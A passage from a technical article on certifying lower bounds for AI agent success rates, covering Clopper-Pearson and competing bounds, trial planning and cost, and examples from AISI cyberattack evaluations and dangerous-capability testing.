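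Suppose the new version alone succeeds on 17 of 100 tasks and the old version alone succeeds on 3, an observed improvement of 14 percentage points. With an error of 2.5% for each bound, 17 out of 20 gives a lower bound of 0.621 for q, and 20 out of 100 gives a lower bound of 0.127 for d. The lower bound on the improvement is then (2 × 0.621 − 1) × 0.127, or about 3 percentage points. It has 95% confidence because the chance that either bound is false is at most 5%.

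### Three or six successes in ten attempts

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks without human help. One test is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10.

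If the attempts were independent and AISI fixed their number in advance, three successes in ten give a 95% lower bound of 0.087, and six in ten give about 0.30. A two-sided 95% interval would lower these bounds to 0.067 and 0.26. An attacker with a success rate of 0.087 would need about twenty independent attempts to have the same chance of at least one success as an attacker with a rate of 0.30 has in five.

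These counts alone do not establish that the newer checkpoint is better at this attack. If both checkpoints had a success rate of 0.45, the earlier one would have a 27% chance of three or fewer successes, and the newer one would have a 26% chance of six or more. AISI has other evidence of an improvement: in 3 of 10 attempts, the newer checkpoint completed a second simulated attack that the earlier one had been unable to complete.

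Scoring each attempt as 1 or 0 ignores how far it got. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps over ten attempts but never finished, so its lower bound is 0. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps in the April test. The bound covers only the probability of completing the whole attack, so measuring partial progress requires a separate metric.

The bounds apply to AISI's test conditions, which included a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. Performance was still improving at that limit, so a larger budget would probably raise the success rate. The lower bound would still hold for a larger budget as long as the extra tokens never turned a success into a failure. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses similar reasoning for tasks with no time limit: if the average test score cannot exceed the true long-run performance, a lower bound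 on the average test score is also a lower bound on long-run performance.

This reasoning does not apply to networks with better defences. AISI's simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have triggered security alerts. Adding defenders or penalties could reduce the success rate below 0.30, or even below 0.087.

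## Choosing the number of trials

A small test may be unable to support the claim testers want to make, even if the agent succeeds in every trial. For example, a perfect record in ten trials can't certify a success rate of 0.90 at 95% confidence. Testers therefore need to choose the required success rate, θ, and the confidence level before they can work out how many trials to run.

### Plans that allow no failures

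The smallest test that can certify θ is one in which the agent has to succeed every time. After n successes in n trials the lower bound is α^(1/n), and it has to reach θ. Taking logarithms of both sides of α^(1/n) ≥ θ gives (1/n) ln α ≥ ln θ. Since ln θ is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln α / ln θ

For θ = 0.95 and α = 0.05, the right-hand side is 2.996/0.0513 = 58.4, so the test needs 59 trials.

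| Required success rate | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 0.95 | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 0.99 | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more trials, but cutting the permitted failure rate to a tenth of its value takes about ten times as many.

The Rule of Three, rearranged to give the number of trials, comes close to the 95% column without a calculator:

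n ≈ 3 / (1 − θ)

This gives 30, 60, 300 and 3,000 trials for the four rates in the table, slightly more than necessary. The 3 becomes 2.3 at 90% confidence and 4.6 at 99%. *evalpower*, a software library for analysing repeated agent runs, uses the exact formula. Under that formula, sixteen runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 17%, at 95% confidence.

The same formula gives the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If an agent fails a quarter of the time, that number is ln 0.05 / ln 0.75, which rounds up to 11. *evalpower* reports this figure for an agent that failed in 4 of 16 runs. However, the 95% interval for that agent's failure rate is 0.073 to 0.524, and at a rate of 0.073 it would take 40 runs. Testers who want to be reasonably sure of seeing a failure should use the low end of the interval to choose the number of runs.

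Engineers who simulate physical systems also use samples of 59. The Dakota simulation toolkit's manual page *method sampling wilks* gives 59 as the default sample size for finding, with 95% confidence, a value that at least 95% of a simulation's outputs stay below. The largest of the 59 outputs serves as that value, because the chance that all 59 fall in the lowest 95% of outputs is only 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%.

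### Plans that allow some failures

A single failure ruins a failure-free plan, so testers may prefer a longer test that allows a few. Suppose the plan allows at most c failures. An agent whose success rate is exactly θ must then have at most an α chance of passing:

Σ (n choose j) · (1 − θ)ʲ · θⁿ⁻ʲ ≤ α

where the sum runs from j = 0 to j = c. The left-hand side falls as n increases, so a program can count upwards until the condition holds:

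```
trials_needed(c, theta, alpha):
    n = c + 1
    while P(at most c failures in n trials at success rate theta) > alpha:
        n = n + 1
    return n
```

This condition is equivalent to requiring a Clopper-Pearson lower bound of at least θ after exactly c failures. For θ = 0.95 at 95% confidence, it gives these plans:

| Failures allowed | Trials | Pass rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 100% |
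| 1 | 93 | 98.9% |
| 2 | 124 | 98.4% |
| 3 | 153 | 98.0% |
| 10 | 336 | 97.0% |
| 20 | 577 | 96.5% |

The first permitted failure requires 34 extra trials, and the third requires 29. In the long run, each additional failure requires a little over 20, because an agent at the threshold fails once in every 20 trials on average. The required pass rate therefore approaches 95% but stays above it. GS and colleagues give a similar list for a threshold of 0.95 at 90% confidence, with 45 trials for no failures, 77 for one, 105 for two and 2,275 for a hundred. The last of these plans still requires a pass rate of 95.6%.

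The confidence level and the required success rate are easy to confuse when both are numbers like 90% and 95%. Collins (2010), in *Binomial Distribution*, a technical report from the US Army Research Laboratory, correctly calculates that demonstrating a reliability of 0.90 at 95% confidence takes 29 trials with no failures or 46 with one. The report's summary swaps the two figures and gives the same trial counts for a reliability of 0.95 at 90% confidence, which actually takes 45 trials with no failures or 77 with one. After 29 trials with no failures, the confidence that the success rate is at least 0.95 is 1 − 0.95²⁹, or only 77%.

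### The chance that a good agent passes

Every plan in the table gives an agent below 0.95 at most a 5% chance of passing, but the plans differ greatly in how likely an agent above 0.95 is to pass. An agent with a success rate of 0.97 has a 17% chance (0.97⁵⁹) of completing 59 trials without a failure. To have an 80% chance of passing that test, an agent would need a success rate of 0.996.

The chance of passing, called the *power* of the test, is the same sum as before with the agent's true success rate p in place of θ.

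| Plan | Chance of passing at p = 0.97 | Chance of passing at p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 59 trials, no failures | 17% | 55% |
| 93 trials, at most 1 | 23% | 76% |
| 124 trials, at most 2 | 28% | 87% |
| 153 trials, at most 3 | 32% | 93% |
| 336 trials, at most 10 | 57% | 99.9% |
| 577 trials, at most 20 | 79% | over 99.9% |

A normal approximation gives a quick estimate of the number of trials needed for an 80% chance:

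n ≈ [(1.645 · √(θ(1 − θ)) + 0.842 · √(p(1 − p))) / (p − θ)]²

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 are the 95th and 80th percentiles of the standard normal distribution. For θ = 0.95 and p = 0.97, the formula gives 630 trials. The exact binomial calculation gives 601 trials with at most 21 failures allowed, a limit that an agent with p = 0.97 has an 80.02% chance of meeting.

The number of trials depends heavily on the margin between the agent and the requirement. With θ = 0.95, the smallest plans that give at least an 80% chance are:

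| True success rate | Trials | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 124 | 2 |
| 0.98 | 234 | 6 |
| 0.97 | 601 | 21 |
| 0.96 | about 2,700 | about 115 |

Halving the margin from 0.02 to 0.01 more than quadruples the number of trials needed. An agent whose success rate is exactly 0.95 meets the requirement, but its chance of passing is at most 5% however many trials are run.

A slightly longer test can be worse than a slightly shorter one. A test of 602 trials still allows only 21 failures, so the extra trial just gives the agent another chance to fail. At p = 0.97, the chance of passing drops to 75% by 623 trials, then jumps to about 81% at 624, where the plan allows a 22nd failure. *Sample Size Calculations for Binomial Distributions* (2025), a blog post with Python code, describes the same jagged pattern in the lower bound when testers assume a fixed pass rate and increase n. It recommends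 choosing n large enough that the bound never falls below the requirement at any larger n. Testers who can guarantee an exact number of runs can instead use the first number that works. If they end up with a few extra runs, they should not discard any to get back to the planned number, since they could choose which ones to discard.

Choosing n, the number of trials, requires a guess at the agent's success rate p before the test, which can come from a pilot test or a similar agent. A wrong guess affects the chance of passing but not the guarantee. The simplest safe practice is to leave the pilot runs out of the final count, since the testers have already seen their results when they choose n.

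### How far the bound falls below the true rate

Sometimes there is no requirement to meet, and the testers simply want the bound to be close to the true success rate. The *shortage* is the amount by which the bound falls below p, or zero if the bound is above p. Its average over repetitions of the experiment is the *expected shortage*:

ES(p) = Σ P(K = k) · max(p − L(k), 0)

where the sum runs over all success counts k from 0 to n.

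For an agent with a true success rate of 0.90, ten trials give a lower bound of 0.741 with probability 0.35, 0.606 with probability 0.39, 0.493 with probability 0.19, and lower values in the remaining cases. The bound averages 0.615, which is 0.285 below the true rate. With 100 trials, the average gap is about 0.06.

The expected shortage depends on the unknown p, so Vincent and colleagues plan with its largest value over all p, the *maximum expected shortage*. Their package, *binomial_cis*, calculates this value for a given confidence level and number of trials. To plan a test, the user sets the confidence level and a limit on the maximum expected shortage, and a search finds the smallest number of trials that meets the limit.

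Finding the worst p is harder than it looks, because the expected shortage can have several peaks. *Mathematical Background*, a page in the package's documentation, starts from the fact that the shortage is the length of the gap between the bound and p. Its average is therefore an integral:

ES(p) = ∫ P(L ≤ x) dx, from x = 0 to x = p

In this expression, p is both the upper limit of the integral and the success rate used to calculate the probability. The integral increases with the upper limit and decreases as the success rate rises. For any range of p from a to b, using b as the limit and a as the success rate therefore gives an upper bound on the expected shortage for every p in that range. The program divides the interval from 0 to 1 into ranges, discards those whose upper bound is below a value already found elsewhere, and keeps dividing the rest until it has located the maximum.

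For the ice-pouring robot, 50 trials in each setting give a maximum expected shortage of 0.118 at 95% confidence. This maximum occurs near a success rate of one half. The bound was 0.119 below the pass rate when no other red objects were in view, but only 0.045 below it when there was another red object, because the pass rate in that setting was farther from one half. The researchers note that robotics papers commonly use fewer than 50 trials.

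They also checked the theory in simulation on five tasks. For each task, they computed 100 separate bounds from 40 trials each and compared them with a success rate estimated from 1,000 trials. The average shortage ranged from 0.077 to 0.122 across tasks, against predictions of 0.078 to 0.127. Between 90 and 97 of each task's 100 bounds were true. The count of 90 is not strong evidence against the 95% guarantee, since a count of 90 or lower has a probability of about 3% for any one task and about 13% for at least one of five.

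These figures are for the researchers' own randomized bound. For the Clopper-Pearson bound at 95% confidence, the maximum expected shortage with n trials is about 0.83/√n + 0.5/n, based on a normal approximation. That is 0.13 for 50 trials, 0.09 for 100 and 0.05 for 300.

When the success rate must exceed a fixed requirement, the chance of passing is a better basis for choosing the number of trials than the expected shortage. With 300 trials, the expected shortage is at most about 0.05, but the test has only about an even chance of certifying that an agent with a true success rate of 0.97 exceeds 0.95.

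### What the test costs

The cost of a test is the number of trials multiplied by the cost of one run, which includes the model, the machines and the grading. The cost of a run varies widely with the model and the length of the task, so the figures here assume $2 per run for illustration.

If an agent succeeds 97% of the time, as its developer believes, the failure-free plan for certifying 0.95 at 95% confidence costs $118 but has only a 17% chance of success. The 601-trial plan raises that chance to 80% and costs $1,202. If the application only needs 0.90, a plan with 76 trials and at most three failures has an 81% chance and costs $152. If the developer can improve the agent to 0.99, certifying 0.95 takes 124 trials and costs $248, with an 87% chance. When an agent is only slightly better than the requirement, improving it may be cheaper than running enough trials to show that it already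 meets the requirement.

Long tasks make trials much more expensive. If tokens cost an average of $1 per million, an attempt at AISI's simulated network attack that used the full 100 million tokens would cost $100. The 59-trial plan would then cost $5,900 and the 601-trial plan $60,100. GS and colleagues could run 10,000 trials for every combination of noise levels because their agents were small neural networks in a simulator. At $2 per run, each combination would have cost $20,000.

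Some designs save money by stopping as soon as the result is clear, but they need different bounds, which a later section covers.

### Certified, shown to fall short, or undecided

An agent that misses the required lower bound has not necessarily been shown to be unreliable. One failure in 59 trials, for instance, is enough to miss a requirement of 0.95, but an agent with a success rate of 0.97 will fail at least once in 83% of such tests. Testers can separate a weak agent from a weak test by calculating an upper bound as well, and reporting one of three verdicts:

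- *Certified*: the lower bound is at least θ.
- *Shown to fall short*: the upper bound is below θ.
- *Undecided*: θ lies above the lower bound and no higher than the upper bound.

Suppose the required success rate is 0.95 and the agent is run for 59 trials, with both bounds at 95% confidence. The agent is certified if it has no failures and falls short if it has seven or more. With one to six failures, the result is undecided.

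Each bound can use the full α of 5% here, although testers who report two bounds together usually have to divide α between them. The testers can wrongly conclude that the agent falls short only if its true success rate is at least θ, and they can wrongly certify it only if the rate is below θ. Since only one of these errors is possible for any given true rate, the chance of a false verdict is at most 5%, as long as the testers fixed θ in advance.

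With 100 trials and a requirement of 0.90, an agent needs at least 96 successes to be certified and falls short with 84 or fewer. The chance of each verdict depends on the true success rate:

| True success rate | Certified | Undecided | Shown to fall short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | under 0.1% | 13% | 87% |
| 0.85 | under 0.1% | 57% | 43% |
| 0.90 | 2% | 94% | 4% |
| 0.95 | 44% | 56% | under 0.1% |
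| 0.98 | 95% | 5% | under 0.1% |

More trials narrow the undecided range as a share of the trials. The range is 85 to 95 successes with 100 trials and 884 to 915 with 1,000. An agent whose success rate is very close to the requirement will usually remain undecided in any test the developer can practically run. The developer then has to improve the agent, lower the requirement or accept the uncertainty.

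GS and colleagues use only two verdicts, "pass" and "fail", which hides the difference between these cases. Their TRPO-Lagrangian car controller succeeded in 95.4% of its trials without noise, but it received a "fail" because its lower bound was just under the required 0.95. An upper bound at the same corrected confidence level would be about 0.959, so the correct verdict is "undecided". The PPO controller for the same car also received a "fail", but it succeeded in only 80.5% of trials, so it does fall short.

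Vincent and colleagues consider a user who needs the ice-pouring robot to succeed at least 60% of the time. The lower bound of 0.641 certifies that rate for the setting without other red objects. For the setting with another red object, they conclude only that they could not claim a 60% success rate. But four successes in 50 trials give a 95% Clopper-Pearson upper bound of 0.174, which supports the stronger conclusion that the robot falls far short of 60% and more trials would waste money.

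## Choosing between Clopper-Pearson and other bounds

The trial counts in the previous section all come from the Clopper-Pearson formula. Several other methods also compute a lower bound from k successes in n trials. Most of them usually give a higher bound, so an agent could pass with fewer trials. The table shows one-sided 95% bounds for two records.

| Method | 95 of 100 | 20 of 20 | At least 95% coverage at every success rate |
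|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.914 | 1.000 | No |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 0.904 | 0.910 | No |
| Wilson | 0.901 | 0.881 | No |
| Agresti-Coull | 0.899 | 0.859 | No |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.899 | 0.867 | No |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.898 | 0.861 | Yes |
| Hoeffding | 0.828 | 0.726 | Yes |

The last column follows from the earlier result that any rule of this kind that exceeds the Clopper-Pearson bound has less than 95% coverage at some success rate.

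### The formulas

The normal approximation treats the pass rate p̂ as if it followed a normal distribution around the true rate, and subtracts a multiple of the standard error:

L = p̂ − z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

For a one-sided 95% bound, z is 1.645. If every trial succeeds, the standard error is zero, so the bound is 1. Lu describes a correction that subtracts a further 1/(2n). This lowers the bound for 95 successes in 100 trials to 0.909, which is still above the Clopper-Pearson value.

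Wilson's method also uses the normal distribution, but it calculates the standard error from each candidate success rate p instead of from p̂. It keeps a candidate if p̂ is no more than z standard errors above it. Solving for the boundary gives

L = (p̂ + z²/2n − z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The Wilson score bound inverts a test in the same way as the Clopper-Pearson bound, but uses an approximate probability instead of the exact binomial one. The related Agresti-Coull method is simpler. It adds z²/2 successes and z²/2 failures (about 1.35 of each for a one-sided 95% bound), then applies the normal-approximation formula to the adjusted counts.

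A Bayesian bound starts from a prior, usually a Beta(a, b) distribution for p. After k successes in n trials, the posterior is Beta(k + a, n − k + b), and the lower bound is its α-quantile. The uniform prior has a = b = 1. The Jeffreys prior, another common default, has a = b = ½ and puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1.

Testers can also put earlier evidence into the prior. A developer who starts from a uniform prior and adds 18 earlier successes with no failures would get a bound of 0.914 from 95 successes in 100 trials, the same as the normal approximation gives. This bound means that p exceeds 0.914 with probability 95% given the prior, so a buyer who doesn't accept the prior has no reason to accept the bound.

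Hoeffding's bound comes from an inequality that limits how often an average strays above its expected value:

P(p̂ ≥ p + ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to α gives

L = p̂ − √(ln(1/α)/(2n))

The same inequality limits errors in the other direction. In an example from *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024), the true rate is 0.5, and the chance that 1,000 samples produce a pass rate of 0.4 or less is at most about two in a billion.

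Hoeffding's bound holds for every p and n, but it is loose for reliable agents because its margin is wide enough for a success rate of 0.5, where outcomes vary most. For 50 successes in 100 trials, it gives 0.378 and Clopper-Pearson gives 0.414, a smaller gap than for 95 successes in 100. If every trial succeeds, certifying a success rate of 0.95 takes 600 trials with Hoeffding's bound and 59 with Clopper-Pearson.

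Hoeffding's bound is more useful for partial scores, because it applies to any independent scores between 0 and 1. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps over its ten attempts at AISI's simulated network attack. If the attempts were independent, Hoeffding's lower bound on the average share of steps completed is 0.113, or 3.6 steps. For robots with graded scores, Vincent and colleagues bound the whole distribution of scores, which can reveal a long tail of poor runs despite a good average.

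### How often the bounds are false

The coverage of each method depends on the true success rate. For 100 trials, the chances of a false bound are:

| True success rate | Normal approximation | Jeffreys | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.900 | 11.7% | 5.8% | 5.8% | 2.4% |
| 0.950 | 11.8% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| 0.973 | 24.4% | 6.5% | 6.5% | 0% |
| 0.980 | 13.3% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |

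The normal approximation is unusable for a certificate at these success rates, and it can get worse as the agent becomes more reliable. An agent with a success rate of 0.99 completes 100 trials without a failure 37% of the time, and the formula then gives a lower bound of 1, which is above the true rate. The other approximate methods have smaller errors, which depend on the exact true rate. Hoeffding's bound never exceeds the true rate at any of the four rates.

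### The case against exact bounds

Many statisticians recommend against Clopper-Pearson for everyday use. In *Approximate is better than "exact" for interval estimation of binomial proportions*, Agresti and Coull (1998) argue that a 95% interval should contain the true success rate about 95% of the time on average over the possible rates. A method whose coverage must never fall below 95%, such as Clopper-Pearson, has coverage well above 95% at almost every rate, so its intervals are wider than they need to be.

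Suppose an agent is run for ten trials and its true success rate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson bound is then correct 98.1% of the time, and Wilson's bound 95.5% of the time. By this standard, Wilson's bound is close to its stated confidence level, while Clopper-Pearson is wrong less than half as often as its level allows. Clopper-Pearson also needs more trials. If every trial succeeds, it takes 59 trials to certify a success rate of 0.95, and Wilson's bound takes 52.

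Advice for practitioners often follows this view. Lu finds little difference between the Wilson, Jeffreys and Agresti-Coull intervals above about 40 trials and notes that Agresti-Coull is the simplest to present. For smaller samples, Lu prefers Wilson or Agresti-Coull to the normal approximation, but recommends exact or Bayesian methods below 20 to 40 trials. *AgentAssay*, which is about testing AI agents, uses Wilson's interval as its main method on the grounds that it has better practical properties for small samples.

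### Why a certificate needs coverage at every success rate

Coverage averaged over success rates is a reasonable standard for someone who computes intervals for many different quantities, such as error bars across a large table of results, because coverage above 95% for some tends to offset coverage below 95% for others. But a certificate concerns one agent with a fixed, unknown success rate. If the method's coverage is below 95% at that rate, repeating the experiment won't raise it.

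For 20 successes in 20 trials, Wilson's 95% lower bound is 0.881. An agent with a true success rate of 0.88 produces this record 7.8% of the time, and the bound is then false because it is above the true rate. That exceeds the stated error limit of 5%. The Clopper-Pearson bound of 0.861 is the highest bound for this record that keeps the error within 5%.

More trials don't remove the excess. After n successes in n trials, Wilson's bound is n/(n + z²). An agent whose true rate is just below this value has a perfect record with probability close to

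(n/(n + z²))ⁿ

As n grows, this probability falls towards a lower limit of e^(−z²), which is 6.7%. Wilson's method needs seven fewer trials than Clopper-Pearson to certify 0.95, but an agent with a success rate just below 0.95 passes the 52-trial test 6.9% of the time.

Wilson's bound is even less reliable for rare successes. One success in 100 trials gives a Wilson bound of 0.0022, over four times the Clopper-Pearson bound of 0.0005. An agent with a true success rate just below 0.0022 succeeds at least once in 100 trials about 20% of the time, and each time Wilson's bound would lead to a false claim that the agent's success rate on a dangerous task is at least 0.0022.

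Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, consider Clopper-Pearson too conservative for practical work unless the user insists on the stated coverage at every success rate. A certified lower bound requires that coverage, so their objection doesn't apply here. Wilson's interval is a good choice for an error bar in a chart, and with thousands of trials the methods differ little unless successes or failures are very rare.

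### The gap between AgentAssay's proof and its rule

*AgentAssay* claims that an agent whose success rate is below the required threshold will pass with probability at most α. Its full proof uses the Clopper-Pearson interval, but its pass rule uses Wilson's. The paper justifies this by saying that Wilson's interval has similar coverage, which is true on average but doesn't prove that the α limit holds for every success rate below the threshold.

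The choice of interval changes the result in one of the paper's examples, where an agent succeeds in 180 of 200 trials and the threshold is 0.85. The lower end of the two-sided 95% Wilson interval is 0.851 (the paper prints 0.853), so the agent passes. The lower end of the Clopper-Pearson interval is 0.8498, so the result would be inconclusive under the formula in the proof.

The guarantee still holds by a wide margin in this example. The rule uses a two-sided interval, which aims for an error of α/2 at the lower end, so an agent with a success rate just below 0.85 would pass only about 2.5% of the time. This margin covers Wilson's excess error in most realistic tests, but not in very small ones. With five trials and a threshold of 0.56, the rule passes an agent that succeeds in all five, which an agent with a success rate just below the threshold does 5.5% of the time.

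*AgentAssay*'s experiments can't show how often weak agents pass. In the comparison of testing methods, every model had a 100% pass rate in every scenario, so no agent fell below the threshold. The paper says that experiments with deliberately weakened agents are in preparation.

Using the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound would close the gap and require fewer trials. For a threshold of 0.85, an agent that never fails needs at least 22 trials to pass under the current rule and 23 under the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval. It needs only 19 under the one-sided bound, which keeps the promised limit of 5%. The one-sided bound would also pass the agent with 180 successes in 200 trials, with a lower bound of 0.858.

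### Exact coverage with a random number

No rule based on the count alone can have an error of exactly 5% at every success rate. In the earlier example of 100 trials at a true rate of 0.90, the error is 2.4% if the bound is false only for scores of 96 or more, and 5.8% if it is also false for 95.

A randomized bound gets there by treating a score of 95 as too high only some of the time. After the trials, the tester draws a number w uniformly between 0 and 1 and solves

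P(K > k) + w · P(K = k) = α

for p. With w = 1 this is the ordinary Clopper-Pearson equation. With w = 0 the solution is the Clopper-Pearson bound for one more success. For 95 of 100, the randomized bound therefore falls somewhere between 0.898 and 0.911, depending on w. It exceeds 0.90 when w is below 0.776. At a true rate of 0.90, the chance of a false bound is then 2.37% plus 0.776 times the 3.39% probability of scoring exactly 95, or 5.0%.

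Voráček proves that the bound's coverage is exactly 1 − α for every success rate, and that no other method with this confidence level is better at excluding success rates below the true one. He applies it to randomized smoothing, a way to certify that small changes to an image won't change how a classifier labels it. The classifier labels many noisy copies of the image, usually 100,000, and the size of the change that can be certified depends on a lower bound for how often it gives the most common label. The gain over an ordinary bound is largest for rates near 1. With 100 samples and α = 0.001, for example, an ordinary bound cannot exceed 0.933, however reliable the classifier is.

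Vincent and colleagues use the same method for their ice-pouring robot. For 38 successes in 50 trials, their bound was 0.641, just above the Clopper-Pearson bound of 0.640, but another draw could have given a bound as high as 0.662. For 4 successes in 50 trials, they reported a bound of 0.035, which could have been anywhere from 0.028 to 0.040 depending on the draw.

The drawback is that two analysts with the same data can reach different conclusions. Suppose an agent needs a bound of 0.90 and succeeds in 95 of 100 trials. Each analyst has a 78% chance of certifying the agent, and there is a 35% chance that exactly one of them does. An analyst who draws a second random number after an unfavourable result raises the chance of certifying the agent to 95%, which breaks the guarantee. Testers using the method should fix the source of the random number in the test plan so that nobody can redraw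 it.

The randomized bound gives its strangest results when every trial succeeds or every trial fails. After a perfect record, the bound is 1 whenever w is 0.05 or less, so one analyst in 20 would report that the agent never fails. After no successes, one analyst in 20 would report a lower bound above zero. Both results are consistent with 95% coverage, but neither is sensible to report to a buyer. Fixing w at ½ removes the randomness and gives a bound of 0.903 for 95 successes in 100 trials, but coverage is no longer guaranteed. When the true success rate is 0.90, this bound exceeds it 5.8% of the time. For a published certificate, a slightly tighter bound rarely justifies using a number that others can't reproduce from the counts.

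### Rare successes and the probability of known outputs

When successes are too rare for a test to record any, the Clopper-Pearson lower bound is 0. A different approach is possible when testers can see the probabilities that the model assigns to its tokens. The probability of a complete output y with tokens y₁ to y_m is the product

P(y) = P(y₁) · P(y₂ | y₁) · … · P(y_m | y₁, …, y_m₋₁)

An output that passes the success test contributes its whole probability to the success rate. If testers know a set S of different successful outputs, then

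p ≥ Σ P(y), summed over all y in S

This is a true lower bound and needs no confidence level, because it doesn't depend on a random sample. It is valid however the testers found the outputs, though a poor search makes it lower.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, published in July 2026, uses this idea for harmful answers to a fixed prompt. "Success" here means a checker labels the answer harmful. The method explores the tree of possible answers token by token. It first compares the model's internal activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers, and uses the difference to find branches that are both probable and likely to turn harmful. When a partial answer already counts as harmful, the method adds its probability to the total and stops exploring that branch, which works because every continuation of a harmful answer is also harmful by definition.

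The researchers tested the method on Microsoft's Phi-4 and a small Llama 3.2 model, with a budget of 1,000 generated tokens per setting. In 40 settings across four prompts, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers, so every Clopper-Pearson lower bound was 0. The new method gave a positive bound in 38 of them. The highest bound was about 1.3 in a million, for a prompt asking how to rob a bank. At that rate, ordinary sampling would need about 750,000 answers on average to find one harmful answer.

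The comparison is less dramatic than it sounds, because 1,000 tokens cover very few complete answers. The reported upper bounds imply that sampling produced only between 11 and 95 answers, far too few to detect a rate of one in a million. Many of the positive bounds are also too small to matter. For one prompt to Phi-4, the highest bound was 3 in 100 trillion.

The bound also applies only to what the success test measures. In three of the experiments, the checker labelled an answer harmful if it contained any of three listed terms. One answer it labelled harmful, to a question about hacking a neighbour's Wi-Fi, warned that this was illegal and then named a general-purpose networking package. The bound is correct for the probability of mentioning a listed term, which may be much higher than the probability of giving useful help to a criminal.

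The probabilities also depend on the temperature and on any rule that restricts sampling to the most likely tokens, so the bound applies only to a model that runs with the same settings. Companies that host models often don't reveal the full token probabilities, so the method is mostly limited to open-weight models and to developers working with their own models.

### Known successful runs of an agent

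The same reasoning applies to an agent that uses tools. A *trajectory* is the full record of a run, including the tokens the model writes and the results the tools return. If the tools always return the same result for the same call, the probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of the model's tokens. If the tools' results are random, the product must also include the probability of each result. Without those factors, the product is a bound only for runs in which the tools return the results in that trajectory.

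*Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., Google DeepMind, 2024) uses the probability of a single solution as a lower bound when other methods fail. A human expert writes a solution to the task, including the reasoning, and the evaluators calculate how likely the model is to produce it word for word. This is a true lower bound on the success rate, but usually an extremely low one. If the model gives each token of a 500-token solution a probability of 0.9, the whole solution has a probability of about 10⁻²³. Even an agent that succeeds on every attempt can have a bound this small from any one solution, because it can phrase its solutions in countless ways.

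*Importance sampling* can cover many trajectories at once. Testers sample from a modified model that succeeds more often, and weight each successful trajectory by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the modified one. The average weight, with failures counted as 0, estimates the original model's success rate. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds* notes that earlier work of this kind gives estimates without guarantees.

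Markov's inequality still gives a crude guarantee. The average weight is never negative and its expected value is at most p, so it exceeds p/α with probability at most α. Multiplying the estimate by α = 0.05 therefore gives a valid 95% lower bound on p. For example, an estimate of one in 100,000 gives a lower bound of one in two million.

### Multiplying the success rates of milestones

Phuong and colleagues also divide long tasks into *milestones*, which the agent must reach in order. They start the agent several times from a state in which it has already passed the earlier milestones, record how often it reaches the next one, and multiply the rates:

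p ≈ P(M₁) · P(M₂ | M₁) · … · P(M_m | M₁, …, M_m₋₁)

If a task has two milestones, each with a success rate of 5%, the whole task has a success rate of 0.25%. In 100 complete runs, only about five provide any information about the second milestone, and there is a 78% chance that all 100 fail. Running each milestone 100 times instead uses roughly the same amount of compute and makes the variance of the estimate almost ten times lower.

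The product of observed rates is only an estimate. To get a lower bound, testers can divide α among the milestones, compute a Clopper-Pearson bound for each, and multiply the bounds. If the agent passes each of the two milestones in 5 of 100 trials, each 97.5% lower bound is 0.016 and their product is 0.00027, which is about a ninth of the estimate but above zero.

The product is a lower bound for the whole task only if the starting states are ones the agent would reach by itself. A state prepared by a human may be better or worse. Testers can use states from the agent's own successful runs, but if the agent reaches the first milestone only five times, 100 trials of the second will reuse those five states and won't be independent. Collecting a new state for every trial would solve this, but it would take about 2,000 attempts at the first milestone, which saves no work compared with 2,000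 complete runs. Testing milestones separately does save work when a milestone always leaves the agent in the same position, for example when the only result that affects the rest of the task is a particular password.

A 2024 test compared success rates estimated from milestones with those observed in complete runs, on ten short tasks involving terminal commands, Python code, logic and mathematics. Most of the runs used GPT-4o and the rest GPT-3.5, with 100 runs for each task and each milestone. When a complete run counted as a success only if the agent passed every milestone in order, the estimates agreed with the observed rates on nine of the ten tasks.

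In the exception, the estimate depended heavily on the starting state. The agent passed the first milestone in only 7 of 100 runs, always with poor-quality work. Starting the second milestone from those runs led to an estimate of 0.1%, below the observed success rate of 1%. Starting it from a human-written solution instead led to an estimate of 4.3%, above the observed rate.

When a complete run needed only a correct final answer to count as a success, the milestone method underestimated the success rate, and the observed rate fell outside the confidence interval for seven of the ten tasks. The agents often skipped milestones or reached them in a different order on the way to the answer. A realistic task, such as fixing several bugs in a program, may have no natural order.

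Ignoring other routes makes the estimate too low. A lower bound remains valid, because an agent that completes the task through the milestones 1% of the time has a total success rate of at least 1%. But the error is serious for a claim that an agent cannot complete a dangerous task, because the true rate may be well above the estimate. The forty failed milestone trials in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, described in the first section, support an upper limit only if the agent has no other route.

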